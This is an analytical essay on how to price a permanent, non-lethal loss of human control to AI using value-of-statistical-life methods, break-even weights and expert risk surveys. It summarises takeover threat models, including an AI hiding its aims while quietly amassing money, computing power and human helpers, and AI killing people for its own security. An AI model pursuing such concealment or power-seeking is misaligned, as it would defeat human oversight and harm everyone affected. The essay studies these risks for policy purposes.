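# Valuing a permanent, non-lethal loss of human control to AI in present-generation cost-benefit terms

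## What it means to lose control to AI without deaths

Governments commonly use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. Analysts put a money value on each change the measure would make, then compare the gains with the costs. When people apply the method to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the gain they count is usually deaths prevented. Spending on AI safety lowers the chance that AI kills people, and analysts put a money value on each life.

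Researchers who worry about AI also describe an outcome in which AI systems come to hold decisive power and humanity permanently loses the ability to decide or correct what happens to it, but people go on living, perhaps rather well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, a term most readers will associate with extinction. Yet a cost-benefit analysis that counts only lives lost would put the cost of this outcome at zero, which implies that a government should spend nothing to prevent it. Such an analysis may omit a real loss to living people, "catastrophe" may be too strong a word for what would happen to them, or both may be partly true.

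### Forms and degrees of disempowerment

Disempowerment means humanity's loss of the ability to decide or correct what happens to it. The kind discussed here is permanent and leaves people alive. Other writers call much the same thing loss of control, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion under that name as diverse and divided.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over civilization's direction, with no realistic means of ever getting it back. Depending on AI, or handing it a task for a while, is not enough. A ministry that lets software run the power grid, but could take the job back next year, has only delegated. It would be disempowerment if no ministry, voter or engineer anywhere could take back control of the grid or anything else important.

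People can lose different things under that definition. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophy paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, separates these losses using two notions of power. Power-over is the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do, and power-to is the capacity to do things oneself. Power-over does not always disempower anyone. A basketball coach, for example, has power over players who consent to it and benefit from it. Bales uses the term "domination" for power-over that is illegitimate. Incapacitation is the loss of power-to, especially the capacity to build a decent daily life with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss, by humans as a species rather than as individuals, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

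Domination can be potential or active. On one view in political philosophy, a master who could order a servant around but never does still dominates the servant. Bales thinks potential domination would follow fairly clearly if AI systems controlled armies and economies and had no concern for human interests. Whether the systems would actively use their power over people is much less certain.

One of these losses can happen without the other, because one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and makes other people more capable too. Similarly, AI systems could become enormously powerful while ordinary people became better able to live well, and humanity could still end up disenfranchised.

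How much control humans lose also matters. Bales describes a case in which humanity keeps control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for their own civilisation. Humanity is then largely disenfranchised, though Bales leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word. For people alive today it hardly seems to be, because they would still govern the only place they are likely to live, though they would have no say over the rest of the galaxy. Radical disempowerment, where humans cannot steer even their own societies, requires much stronger assumptions about AI, such as that systems will have goals spanning vast scales of space and time and will pursue them without limit. Bales considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

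### Seizure and drift

Bales writes about takeover in the ordinary sense, where AI systems actively seize power. Such a takeover would happen at an identifiable time. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how a system might hide its aims while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers, so that people find out when they can no longer meaningfully resist.

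Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that happens at no identifiable moment and for which possibly no one is to blame. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, these institutions need people to function. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and even a totalitarian state needs humans to staff its security forces. If machines can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers more cheaply, that need disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as oil states already depend less on theirs.

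Humans can lose control to AI without anyone plotting it, because firms and ministries automate when their competitors do. Remedies for one problem can also cause harm elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone whom AI puts out of work, it gains leverage over people who are losing their own leverage over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but important decisions are made elsewhere. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

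A gradual loss of control is harder to fit into a cost-benefit analysis than a sudden seizure of power. An analyst can ask how far a measure would lower the probability of a seizure, but a gradual loss has no single event to assign a probability to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* a point where "we no longer have a say in what happens", and adds that such transitions are not sharp. People living through one might also welcome each step, such as cheaper medical care or faster courts, which makes it harder to tell what they would have paid to prevent the overall loss of control.

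### Extinction, dictatorship and unemployment

A broad definition of disempowerment includes extinction, since extinction would also end human influence. The narrower definition used here excludes it because cost-benefit analysis already puts a price on death but not on the loss to survivors. Disempowerment could still make extinction more likely. Bales notes that many decisions today rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard.

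A human dictatorship built with AI is harder to classify. It disempowers nearly everybody, but a human still decides, whereas disenfranchisement in Bales's sense leaves no central role even for a single human ruler. An ordinary citizen might not notice much difference, since both outcomes take away the vote and the protection it gave. But a human dictatorship leaves more ways out, because dictators die and have always needed soldiers who might refuse an order. An automated army would remove the need for those soldiers, which could narrow the gap between the two outcomes.

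Unemployment is a smaller loss than losing control to AI. Someone who loses a job to AI loses income and perhaps standing, but can still vote, sue, organise and retrain, and a later government can change the policy. Kulveit and colleagues worry about mass unemployment mainly as a route to disempowerment, because so much human influence depends on employers and states needing people.

### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

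The practice of calling such outcomes existential catastrophes owes much to Ord (2020). *The precipice* defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's long-term potential, judged by which futures remain open. Extinction closes off every future, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilization can also destroy that potential, as can an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

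A well-fed but powerless humanity does not obviously fit that description. Kulveit and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They argue that even if life became no worse than it is today, people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards goals of their own choosing, and humanity's potential would be lost.

Most of that loss falls on people not yet born, so an analyst who counts only the living leaves out that part. This partly explains the puzzle, because the term "existential catastrophe" takes in future people's losses and the estimate of zero does not. But zero is a strange estimate even of what the living lose.

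### Three test cases

The answer depends heavily on what life after the takeover is like, so it helps to fix three cases.

In the comfortable takeover, people's living standards stay the same or improve. A woman in Lyon might have a good flat, better medical care than money can buy today, and no need to work. She can still vote, but AI systems decide what to build, which laws apply and where research goes, and no human can overrule or replace them.

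In the poor takeover, AI-run industry has bid up the price of land and energy, and people have fallen to bare subsistence, with enough food to live on, a shared room, and little medicine. Nobody orders them about, but they are too poor to do much and have no way to change the arrangement.

In the coerced takeover, AI systems closely control daily life. They assign people homes, listen to conversations, forbid certain meetings and kinds of study, and punish evasion. Food and health care may be adequate.

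All three cases involve disenfranchisement and at least potential domination. The poor case adds incapacitation. The coerced case adds active domination, which also incapacitates people if it is severe enough. Real outcomes would be less clear-cut, and one case could turn into another.

### Would people survive?

The main reason for expecting survivors is that sparing people would require very little of AI systems. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the premise that systems with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But by working around people, the systems would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very slight motive would then be enough. The systems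 might care about humans a little, or another party that cares might compensate them for sparing people.

Redwood Research lists several gaps in this argument. Systems that are in a hurry or racing one another might not accept even a short delay, and very low priorities often go unmet. People could also die in the struggle for power itself, however few resources it would take to keep them alive. The rough guess in the notes is that about half of the people now alive would die in a takeover. Survivors could also face grim conditions, such as being kept in a shelter after a system boils the oceans. The notes count some drastic changes to a person's mind without informed consent as death, so the guess already includes the most extreme coercion among the deaths.

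*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and expects the survivors to live well. It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something from them, while superintelligent systems would have no use for people and so would lack that reason to make them miserable. This assumes the systems value humanity at least slightly. One commenter replied that leaving the Earth the small share of sunlight it receives would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, which billionaires do not do for strangers.

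An AI might also kill people for its own security. A footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that this would be much easier than watching humans closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Bales partly answers this by arguing that peaceful trade may be safer for the AI, because force invites retaliation, especially if humans have AI systems of their own or can ally with some systems against others. That answer applies only while humans still have something to offer or some way to threaten the AI.

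The more serious doubt is that people may survive the takeover but later lose what they live on. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and how supply chains for human goods could wither as human customers came to matter less. Without political power, people could not vote themselves a guaranteed share of the wealth or enforce an earlier promise of one. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction. A cost-benefit account should include those later deaths in the death toll, even if the takeover itself was peaceful.

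These arguments suggest that survival is likely enough to justify estimating the value of avoiding a non-lethal takeover, but they do not establish that people would survive. None of them rests on data, and Redwood Research calls its own notes "pretty low-effort".

### The units of account

Present-generation accounting is cost-benefit analysis that counts only effects on people alive now. It leaves out future people, the AI systems themselves and humanity's possible future in the galaxy. Because it does not rely on a contested view about how much future people matter, a safety measure whose benefits exceed its costs on these terms should be easier to defend to a finance ministry.

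Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on a loss using willingness to pay, the most a person would give to avoid it. If each of a million people would pay $200 to remove a small risk, removing it is worth $200 million. The value of a statistical life (VSL), about $10 million in US policy, applies the same idea to death. It is the total a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Analysts can also use willingness to accept, the least people would take to put up with a loss, which is often much higher.

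Health economists tend to measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than being dead. If a person with 40 healthy years ahead dies now, they lose 40 QALYs. If a poor takeover instead leaves them 30 years at a weight of 0.7, they have 21 QALYs and lose 19. In a comfortable takeover, excellent medicine might give the same person 50 healthy years, which is a gain of 10 QALYs by this measure.

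The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from what the weights measure. The usual questionnaires ask about pain, mobility, anxiety and whether people can carry on their everyday activities, but not whether anyone can vote the authorities out. A coerced takeover would lower scores only to the extent that it made people ill or anxious or kept them from their usual activities. The woman in Lyon would have the higher score even though she has lost any say in how her world is run.

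## The value of a statistical life and how to extend it to non-lethal losses

VSL, unlike a QALY score, starts from the trades people make between money and a small risk of dying. Anything they expect to get from staying alive can influence those trades, including things that no health questionnaire covers. This makes VSL a more promising basis for pricing a loss of control. But economists designed it for deaths, and applying it to survivors takes an extra step.

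### Small payments and one expected death

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, imagines 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so one death is expected among them. If each person would pay $900 to remove the risk, the group would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so its value of a statistical life (VSL) is $9 million. Dividing $900 by 1/10,000 gives the same figure. The VSL is based on what people would pay to remove a very small risk, not on a price anyone has put on their own life.

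The same number comes out of a model of one person's choice, which Hammitt (2020) sets out in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*. Let p be the probability that she dies this year and w her wealth. Her utility, the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for her, is u_alive(w) if she survives and u_dead(w) if she does not. Utility after death need not be zero, because she may care about what her family inherits. Her prospects are then worth

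(1 − p) × u_alive(w) + p × u_dead(w).

If a safety measure cuts p by a small amount, her prospects improve by that amount times the gap between u_alive and u_dead. Paying for the measure makes them worse by the number of dollars times the marginal utility of money, which is the good that one more dollar would do her, averaged over the chances of living and dying. The most she would pay is the sum at which the gain and the cost cancel out. Dividing that sum by the cut in risk gives

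VSL = [u_alive(w) − u_dead(w)] ÷ expected marginal utility of money.

Suppose surviving is worth 100 units more to her than dying, and a dollar is worth 0.00001 of a unit. Her VSL is then $10 million, and she would pay about $1,000 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000. If she became richer, each dollar would matter less to her, so her VSL would go up even if she enjoyed life no more than before.

### Wages, surveys and official figures

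Most US estimates of VSL come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and economists try to isolate the part of the wage that compensates for the danger. This extra pay is occasionally explicit, and Viscusi mentions that elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo received an extra $1,000 a year because elephants pose the greatest risk to zookeepers. It is usually small and hard to see. At the average American risk of dying on the job, about 1 in 25,000 a year, a VSL of $9 million implies $360 a year in extra pay.

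Economists also ask people directly what they would pay. *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* gives the example of people who would each pay €200 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which implies a VSL of €2 million. British officials rely more on these surveys because wage studies in Britain have given unstable results.

VSLs vary widely around these averages. According to Viscusi, workers in high-risk jobs have a VSL far below $9 million, while workers in safer jobs have one of $20 million or more, presumably in part because people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs. Published estimates may also be biased if researchers and journals favor some results over others. Viscusi, who did much to build this literature, finds significant bias of this sort, but his corrected estimates are close to the values that agencies use.

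The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, start from the $13.4 million that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses for 2024. They scale it by national income to reach a global average of 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that corrects for differences in local prices. US federal practice is fairly uniform, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance in February partly because it was out of line with other agencies' guidance.

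The round figure of $10 million is therefore out of date. It matches the Department of Transportation's value for 2016 or 2017. Using it keeps the arithmetic simple and makes safety measures look less worthwhile than current figures would.

### Everything a person expects from staying alive

American regulators used to value a death by the lost earnings and medical costs it caused. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used this method to assess a rule on workplace hazard warnings and found that the costs exceeded the benefits, so the White House budget office rejected the rule. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he replaced the earnings figure with a VSL of $3 million, about ten times as much. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

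Lost earnings leave out most of what a dead person loses. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* makes this point about pandemic deaths, and Pega and colleagues say that VSL should cover intangibles such as "the joys of life" as well as money. In Hammitt's model, u_alive depends on the person's future longevity, health and income "and other factors", and the model does not restrict what those factors are. If a person values choosing her own work, speaking freely or being able to vote a government out, she would lose those things too by dying, and her VSL already includes their value.

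Wage studies cannot separate the value of freedom from the value of everything else a person loses by dying. A roofer who takes a more dangerous job risks losing all of it at once, so his wage reflects what the whole is worth to him, not what each part is worth. VSL therefore includes the value of freedom, but an analyst still has to estimate what share of the total a takeover would destroy.

That share is the disempowerment weight, λ. Suppose the same person also faces a small probability of living through a non-lethal takeover, and her utility in that case is u_takeover(w). By the same reasoning as before, the most she would pay per unit of takeover risk is the gap between u_alive and u_takeover, divided by the marginal utility of money. As long as both risks are small, the marginal utility of money is nearly the same in both calculations. Dividing what she would pay to avoid takeover by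 what she would pay to avoid death cancels it out and leaves

λ = [u_alive(w) − u_takeover(w)] ÷ [u_alive(w) − u_dead(w)].

On a scale where her expected life under human control scores 100 and death scores 0, a takeover that leaves her at 80 has a λ of 0.2. One that leaves her at −10, perhaps under severe coercion, has a λ of 1.1, which means that she would rather die. A takeover that makes her life better overall, at 105, has a λ of −0.05, and she would pay nothing to prevent it. The value of a safety measure is then

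change in probability × λ × VSL × number of people affected.

The λ in this formula is an average over people who may differ widely. Multiplying an average λ by an average VSL gives the wrong total if the two are correlated, for example if richer people, who have higher VSLs, also mind a loss of control more.

### The precedent of injuries

Pricing a non-lethal loss as a fraction of VSL is already routine in road safety. In 2011, the US Department of Transportation told analysts to multiply VSL by a fraction for each level of injury. The department's truck and bus regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, still uses the same fractions in its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026). The dollar values below are those fractions multiplied by the current VSL of $14.2 million.

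| Injury level | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Fatal | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

A regulator that expects a brake rule to prevent ten serious injuries can count the benefit as 1.05 statistical lives saved. The formula for λ would be the same with "permanent loss of control" in place of "serious injury", so an analyst who used it would not be asking a finance ministry to accept a new kind of reasoning.

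However, the fractions cannot be applied directly to a loss of control. They come from estimates of the QALYs that crash victims lose, so they leave out political rights too. The scale also stops at 1, so it cannot represent an outcome worse than death, and it has no values for gains.

FMCSA counts medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs separately from the fractions, which cover only lost quality of life. An analyst of takeover has to decide whether to do the same. Here λ covers the whole loss to the person, so adding her lost income would count it twice.

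### Deaths and lost consumption in one unit

A poor takeover is partly a loss of consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. To compare pandemics with economic disasters, Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, work out how large a fall in consumption would be as bad as a death. Pandemics kill people but may leave survivors' incomes much the same, while economic disasters make everyone poorer.

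Their calculation uses two numbers. The first is VSL as a multiple of a person's lifetime consumption. Estimates of this multiple run from about 3 to 10, and the calculation mostly uses 7. The second, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as someone gets richer. If η is 2, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption, so halving someone's consumption hurts three times as much as cutting it by a quarter.

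If a person's normal consumption is set at 1, their utility is −1. One more unit of consumption would be worth 1 unit of utility at that point, so a VSL of 7 means that death lowers utility by 7, to −8. A living person's utility is −8 when consumption is one-eighth of normal, so death is as bad as an 87.5% fall in consumption. A higher η makes the equivalent fall smaller, because severe poverty then lowers utility more. At an η of 4, the paper's formula gives about 64%, although its printed figure implies 58%.

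Martin and Pindyck then apply this to whole populations. An event that killed 5% of people, roughly the share the 1918 influenza killed in Europe and the United States, would be as bad as a permanent 26% fall in everyone's consumption. If it killed 10%, the equivalent fall would be 41%.

The method also works in reverse, converting a fall in consumption into a λ. If η is 2 and VSL is 7 times lifetime consumption, λ is about 0.016 for a permanent 10% fall, 0.14 for a 50% fall and 0.43 for a 75% fall.

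These values are probably too high for very large falls in consumption. Martin and Pindyck put average US consumption at about $41,000 a year in 2017, so the model implies that living on less than about $5,100 is worse than death for an average American. Many people around the world live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Losing a comfortable life may be harder to bear than always having been poor, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The conversion also covers only material loss. In a comfortable takeover consumption does not fall, so the method gives a λ of zero or less.

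### A break-even calculation

Analysts can use λ without agreeing on its value, by calculating how large it would have to be for a safety measure's benefits to cover its cost. Suppose the United States, with 330 million people, could spend $400 billion to lower the probability of a purely non-lethal takeover by 0.1 percentage points. The cost and risk reduction follow figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by Shulman and Thornley.

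Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points for 330 million people prevents 330,000 expected cases of disempowerment. If each were as bad as a death, valued at $10 million, the benefit would be $3.3 trillion. The measure costs $400 billion, so it breaks even if λ, the badness of disempowerment as a fraction of the badness of death, is about 0.12.

Less favourable assumptions raise the break-even weight. Suppose the VSL is $7 million, about half the current Department of Transportation figure of $14.2 million, and the government pays now for a benefit that arrives in ten years. Discounting at 7% a year roughly halves the benefit's value. The measure is then worth $1.17 trillion if λ is 1, and the break-even weight is about 0.34, compared with 0.085 at the current VSL with no discounting.

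A weight of 0.12 is slightly more than the Department of Transportation assigns to a serious injury, and 0.34 lies between a severe and a critical one. In Martin and Pindyck's terms, a loss weighted at 0.12 is about as bad as permanently losing a little under half of one's consumption. A takeover that was coerced or left people poor could easily be that bad. This is a demanding standard for a comfortable takeover, because people would have to mind the loss of control itself about as much as losing nearly half their consumption.

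Whom the analyst counts may matter more than the choice of VSL or discount rate. A takeover would presumably affect the whole world. If the analyst counts all 8.1 billion people now alive and uses the global average VSL that Pega and colleagues calculate, the same 0.1-point cut would be worth about $30 trillion at λ = 1, and the undiscounted break-even weight would fall to about 0.013. A US agency that counts only benefits to Americans would not use these figures, but limiting the analysis to the present generation does not in itself require excluding people in other countries.

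### Large risks and shared losses

VSL comes from choices about tiny risks that affect one person at a time. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts VSL because it does not apply directly to changes in risk approaching 1 in 100 in a single year. An AI takeover could be a bigger risk still, and it would affect everyone together.

Part of the difficulty is that people have limited money. Hammitt calculates what someone with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million would pay for larger and larger cuts in the risk of dying this year. They would pay $9,210 for a cut of 1 in 1,000, or $9.2 million per expected death prevented, which is 8% below VSL. For a cut of 1 in 100, they would pay $48,600, or $4.9 million per expected death prevented. Hammitt finds the $48,600 implausible, since American households with incomes of about $60,000 spend an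 average of $54,000 a year on everything.

The break-even example involves a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, so this problem hardly affects it. Using Hammitt's $9,210 in place of $10,000 moves the break-even weight from 0.12 to 0.13. Under the most extreme of Hammitt's assumptions about how fast willingness to pay falls as people spend more, the weight rises only to 0.21. For a programme that claimed to remove ten percentage points of risk, multiplying the reduction by VSL would give a sum that people could not pay.

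Martin and Pindyck expect the opposite error. They think people would pay much more than VSL implies to avoid certain death or a high chance of it. Money is of little use to someone who will probably die, which can make her more willing to spend it, but she still cannot spend more than she has. The compensation she would demand has no such limit. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, points out that if money is worthless to a person once she is dead, no sum may be enough to make her accept a very high risk of dying. Survivors of a takeover might still have uses for money, so the effect would be weak if the takeover were comfortable, but it could be nearly as strong as for death if the rulers had abolished private spending.

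Adding up these values over a whole country creates another problem. Valuing every American at $10 million gives $3,300 trillion, around a hundred times what the country produces in a year. Martin and Pindyck note that such totals can easily exceed decades of national output. A country could not pay that much to avoid a catastrophe that was sure to happen, though a thousandth of the total may still be a reasonable price for removing a one-in-a-thousand risk. Martin and Pindyck also show that the amounts people would pay to avert each of two large catastrophes add up to more than they would pay to avert both. A government that valued protection against pandemics, AI deaths and non-lethal takeover separately and then summed the results would overstate the benefit.

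A shared loss may also be worse for each person than the same loss suffered alone. When a roofer dies in a fall, his children can inherit his savings and still vote and choose their careers. In a takeover, they lose control along with him, and the extra wages he accepted for working on roofs are poor evidence of what he would pay to spare them. People may also pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, catastrophic or poorly understood. Hammitt considers this plausible but finds only weak evidence on how much more.

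The best reply to these worries is that λ is a ratio. If VSL is the wrong price for a large risk because people have limited budgets, the same distortion affects what they would pay to avoid either death or takeover, so much of it cancels in the ratio. Broome's argument supports setting λ in terms of wellbeing from the start. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death, but the money a person would pay or accept for a risk does not rise in proportion to it. Broome compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length, and a ratio between two losses of wellbeing does not depend on money.

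The reply only partly succeeds. The children's loss, for example, has no counterpart in an ordinary death, so the ratio depends on whether the analyst compares takeover with one person dying or with everyone dying. The break-even weight also compares a sum of money with a loss, not one loss with another, so any error in VSL makes the weight wrong too. If $5 million were the right value for risks of this kind, the break-even weight in the American example would double to 0.24, while λ would not change. A government could avoid this problem by starting from what it already spends on preventing deaths. If it would pay $100 billion for a given cut in the risk that AI kills everyone, and judged λ relative to that outcome to be 0.2, it should pay up to about $20 billion for an equal cut in the risk of a non-lethal takeover, whatever the right VSL is.

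## How existing estimates and legal thresholds count a takeover without deaths

Published estimates of what AI safety is worth to living people have no equivalent of λ. They start from a probability of catastrophe and a monetary value for each death, and rarely account for how many people would survive a takeover. This can overstate or understate the value of safety measures, depending on whether the probability includes takeovers that people survive.

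### Two opposite errors

Let f be the share of living people whom a takeover would kill, averaged over the ways it might go. Each survivor loses λ, so the average loss per person, measured in deaths, is

f + (1 − f) × λ.

If half of all people die and λ is 0.3, the loss is 0.65. Treating every takeover as if it killed everyone would put the loss at 1, about 54% too high, while counting only the deaths would put it at 0.5, about 23% too low.

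| Share killed (f) | Weight for survivors (λ) | Actual loss | If every takeover counts as death | If only deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.5 |

Counting only deaths and counting every takeover as death both introduce little error if takeover kills nearly everyone, but if most people survive, the choice of method can change the estimated loss several-fold. The last two rows show unusual cases. Even counting only deaths slightly overstates the loss if survivors are better off than before, and counting every takeover as death still understates it if survivors would rather be dead.

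The formula assumes that a safety measure makes lethal and non-lethal takeovers less likely in the same proportion. Some measures might make takeover less deadly but no less likely, for example by getting AI systems to care slightly about people. Someone who would have died but instead lives without control gains 1 − λ, or 0.7 in the example. For these measures, the two errors reverse direction. Counting only deaths overstates the benefit because it credits the measure with a full life saved, while treating every takeover as death understates it because it gives the measure no credit.

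### What forecasters were asked

The most widely cited probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of the 2023 survey. Each respondent saw one of three questions about catastrophe, all of which concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

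| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Two researchers could both answer 10%, one expecting AI to kill everyone and the other expecting it to keep everyone under close guard. Someone who expects a comfortable takeover might answer 0%, because "similarly" and "severe" suggest something about as bad as extinction. The answers therefore combine lethal takeovers with an unknown share of non-lethal ones, and nobody can separate the two using the published figures.

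The answers are also too sensitive to wording to help much. Respondents asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, even though the second category includes the first and so must be at least as probable. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents assumed that machines will one day outperform humans at everything and divided their probability among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad outcomes received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The mean is well below those for the joined questions, perhaps because some respondents would not call every form of disempowerment extremely bad. Grace and colleagues put more weight on how close the medians are, and suggest that most people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction or something like it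 in mind.

AI Impacts kept the joined wording in its next survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the median for the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Portfolio warns that these are not probabilities of extinction alone. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Other surveys have used similar wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at a Harvard event, adapted the general question and found a mean of 50.5% before the event. The attendees had chosen to come, so their answers show little about what experts think.

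People often drop the distinction when they repeat these numbers. Jones, whose spending model appears below, cites the AI Impacts medians as estimates of "existential risk", which is a fair summary only if readers remember that the term covers more than extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%, and his definition includes dystopias that people survive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that figure as a probability of human extinction.

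News coverage also groups loss of control with extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026) reported Christiano's remark under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. An analyst could use Hubinger's number with a VSL directly, but would need values for f and λ to use Christiano's warning.

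### How many people would die

Few researchers have given separate figures for takeover and for deaths from takeover. Redwood Research's rough guess is that about half of the people now alive would die in a takeover. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover at 11%. His figures imply about a 50% chance that most people would die if AI took over, which is a different quantity from the share of people who would die. Both guesses come from the same small research community, so their agreement is weak evidence.

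Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die in that period from any cause. Growiec and Prettner list his "p(doom)" as about 50%, and say the term typically refers to extinction. Multiplying that 50% by a VSL would count more than twice as many deaths as he expected.

Forecasts of extinction alone tend to be lower than forecasts that combine it with other outcomes. Forecasters in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. Growiec and Prettner attribute to AI 3 percentage points of the probability that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, give to extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Dividing 3% by the AI Impacts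 medians of 5% and 10% would put f between 0.3 and 0.6. But these figures come from different people answering different questions, and Metaculus forecasters have little reason to predict extinction, since nobody would be alive to reward them for being right.

One half is therefore a reasonable working value for f, but it is poorly supported. It also leaves out the later deaths that Kulveit and colleagues fear. An analyst should count those deaths in the year they occur, because a person who dies thirty years after a takeover loses fewer years of life than one who dies during it, but also lives for thirty years without control.

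### A benefit sum built on deaths

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's 10% risk from AI with 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, which gives a total risk of about 17% over a century and 1.85% over a decade. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, they conclude that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

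Ord's 10% includes some futures in which people survive, so 1% is probably too high as a risk of death. If only half of the AI risk were lethal, the century figure would fall to about 12.5% and the average American's ten-year risk to about 0.7%. However, Ord's pandemic figure leaves out pandemics that would kill billions of people but from which humanity would eventually recover, and including them would raise the estimated risk of death.

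The inflated AI figure has little effect on their conclusion, because they do not use the 17% to calculate the benefit. They assume instead that their safety measures cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, as in the break-even example above. That lowers each American's risk of dying by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the transport department's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today, so their share is about $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

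The argument counts only prevented deaths as benefits. Its estimate of the risk of death is too high because it includes some non-lethal takeovers, yet it includes no value for preventing those takeovers. Shulman and Thornley list several reasons their sum is too low, including smaller catastrophes, unusually unpleasant deaths and benefits to other countries, but they do not list survivors' loss of control.

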